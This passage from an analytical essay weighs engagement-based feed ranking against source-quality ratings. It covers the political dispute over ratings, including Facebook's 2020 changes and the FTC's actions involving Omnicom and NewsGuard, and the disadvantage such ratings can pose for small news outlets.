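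Engagement also reflects people's actual choices. Moving users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020 cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. People can scroll for an hour and regret it, so time spent doesn't prove benefit, but engagement ranking very likely finds some things people want. Economists often trust choices more than survey answers because people may say what they think they ought to want, such as more foreign news, and then skip it when it's offered.

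The alternatives also depend on contestable decisions by whoever rates the sources, words the survey, chooses which groups must agree or grades the answers. Engagement ranking involves judgement too, because engineers decide how much weight to give a reply, but nobody has to decide which newspapers tell the truth. Chronological feeds also avoid that decision, but in the 2020 experiment they showed people more content from untrustworthy sources.

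These are good reasons to keep engagement as a sign of what interests people, but not to rely on it alone. If the content of questionable posts gives them an advantage of only a few percent, a modest weight on another signal could reverse the order of posts that interest a reader about equally, without changing most of the feed.

### The dispute over source ratings

The main political objection to source ratings is that they favour one side. After Facebook gave more weight to its quality rating in 2020, The Federalist's *Following the Election, Facebook Tightens Choke on News Outlets It Disagrees With* (2020) described the change as censorship that benefited CNN, the New York Times and NPR. According to the Deccan Herald, Facebook's executives had scaled back or vetoed other measures partly because they feared that right-wing publishers would suffer disproportionately.

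The American government has since acted on this objection in advertising. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, approved the advertising company Omnicom's purchase of a rival on certain conditions. One bars Omnicom from withholding advertising from publishers because of their politics unless an individual client asks it to (FTC, 2025). The FTC had also demanded records from NewsGuard, which sued in February 2026, arguing that the government has no business deciding what counts as a fair balance of private expression (NewsGuard, 2026).

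A judge declined to block the FTC while the case continued, and NewsGuard appealed, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the FTC closed its investigation in April, after three more advertising groups agreed not to collude in using such ratings. An American platform that used outside ratings to rank its feed might reasonably expect similar trouble, though neither the case nor the investigation concerned feed ranking.

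NewsGuard replies that its standards are journalistic and that it rates Newsmax well below Fox News, though both are conservative, according to MediaPost's *FTC*. NewsGuard also told the FTC that both political sides accuse it of bias. That doesn't prove its ratings are fair, since one side could be right, and agreement between raters is better evidence. Lin and colleagues found that raters rank news sources in broadly similar orders, so most ratings are unlikely to be one organisation's arbitrary choices, although several raters could share the same bias.

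Fair ratings will reduce one side's reach more if its outlets publish more falsehoods, so an unequal effect doesn't prove that the ratings are biased. Researchers could test for bias by fact-checking random articles from left-wing and right-wing outlets with the same score. If one group made fewer errors, its ratings would be too harsh.

Small outlets have a different complaint, because some measures of quality, such as Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating, partly measure size. Cunningham and colleagues list web traffic, search traffic and a site's position in the network of links among the signals Facebook has used. A new local paper could do badly on all of these without publishing anything false. *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (Brown and Levin, 2020) reports that Facebook also used to favour outlets that were open about who wrote their articles, but dropped this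 signal in December 2021 because it had no significant effect on the news people saw.

Platforms could reduce this harm by treating unrated outlets as neutral and using only the part of a rating that covers false content. An outlet would lose reach for repeated falsehoods, but not for being new or for having no page about its owners. But a publisher with a bad record could start again under a new name. A platform can avoid rating outlets by showing less of all kinds of news, as Facebook did from 2021, though high-quality outlets then lose much of their audience too.
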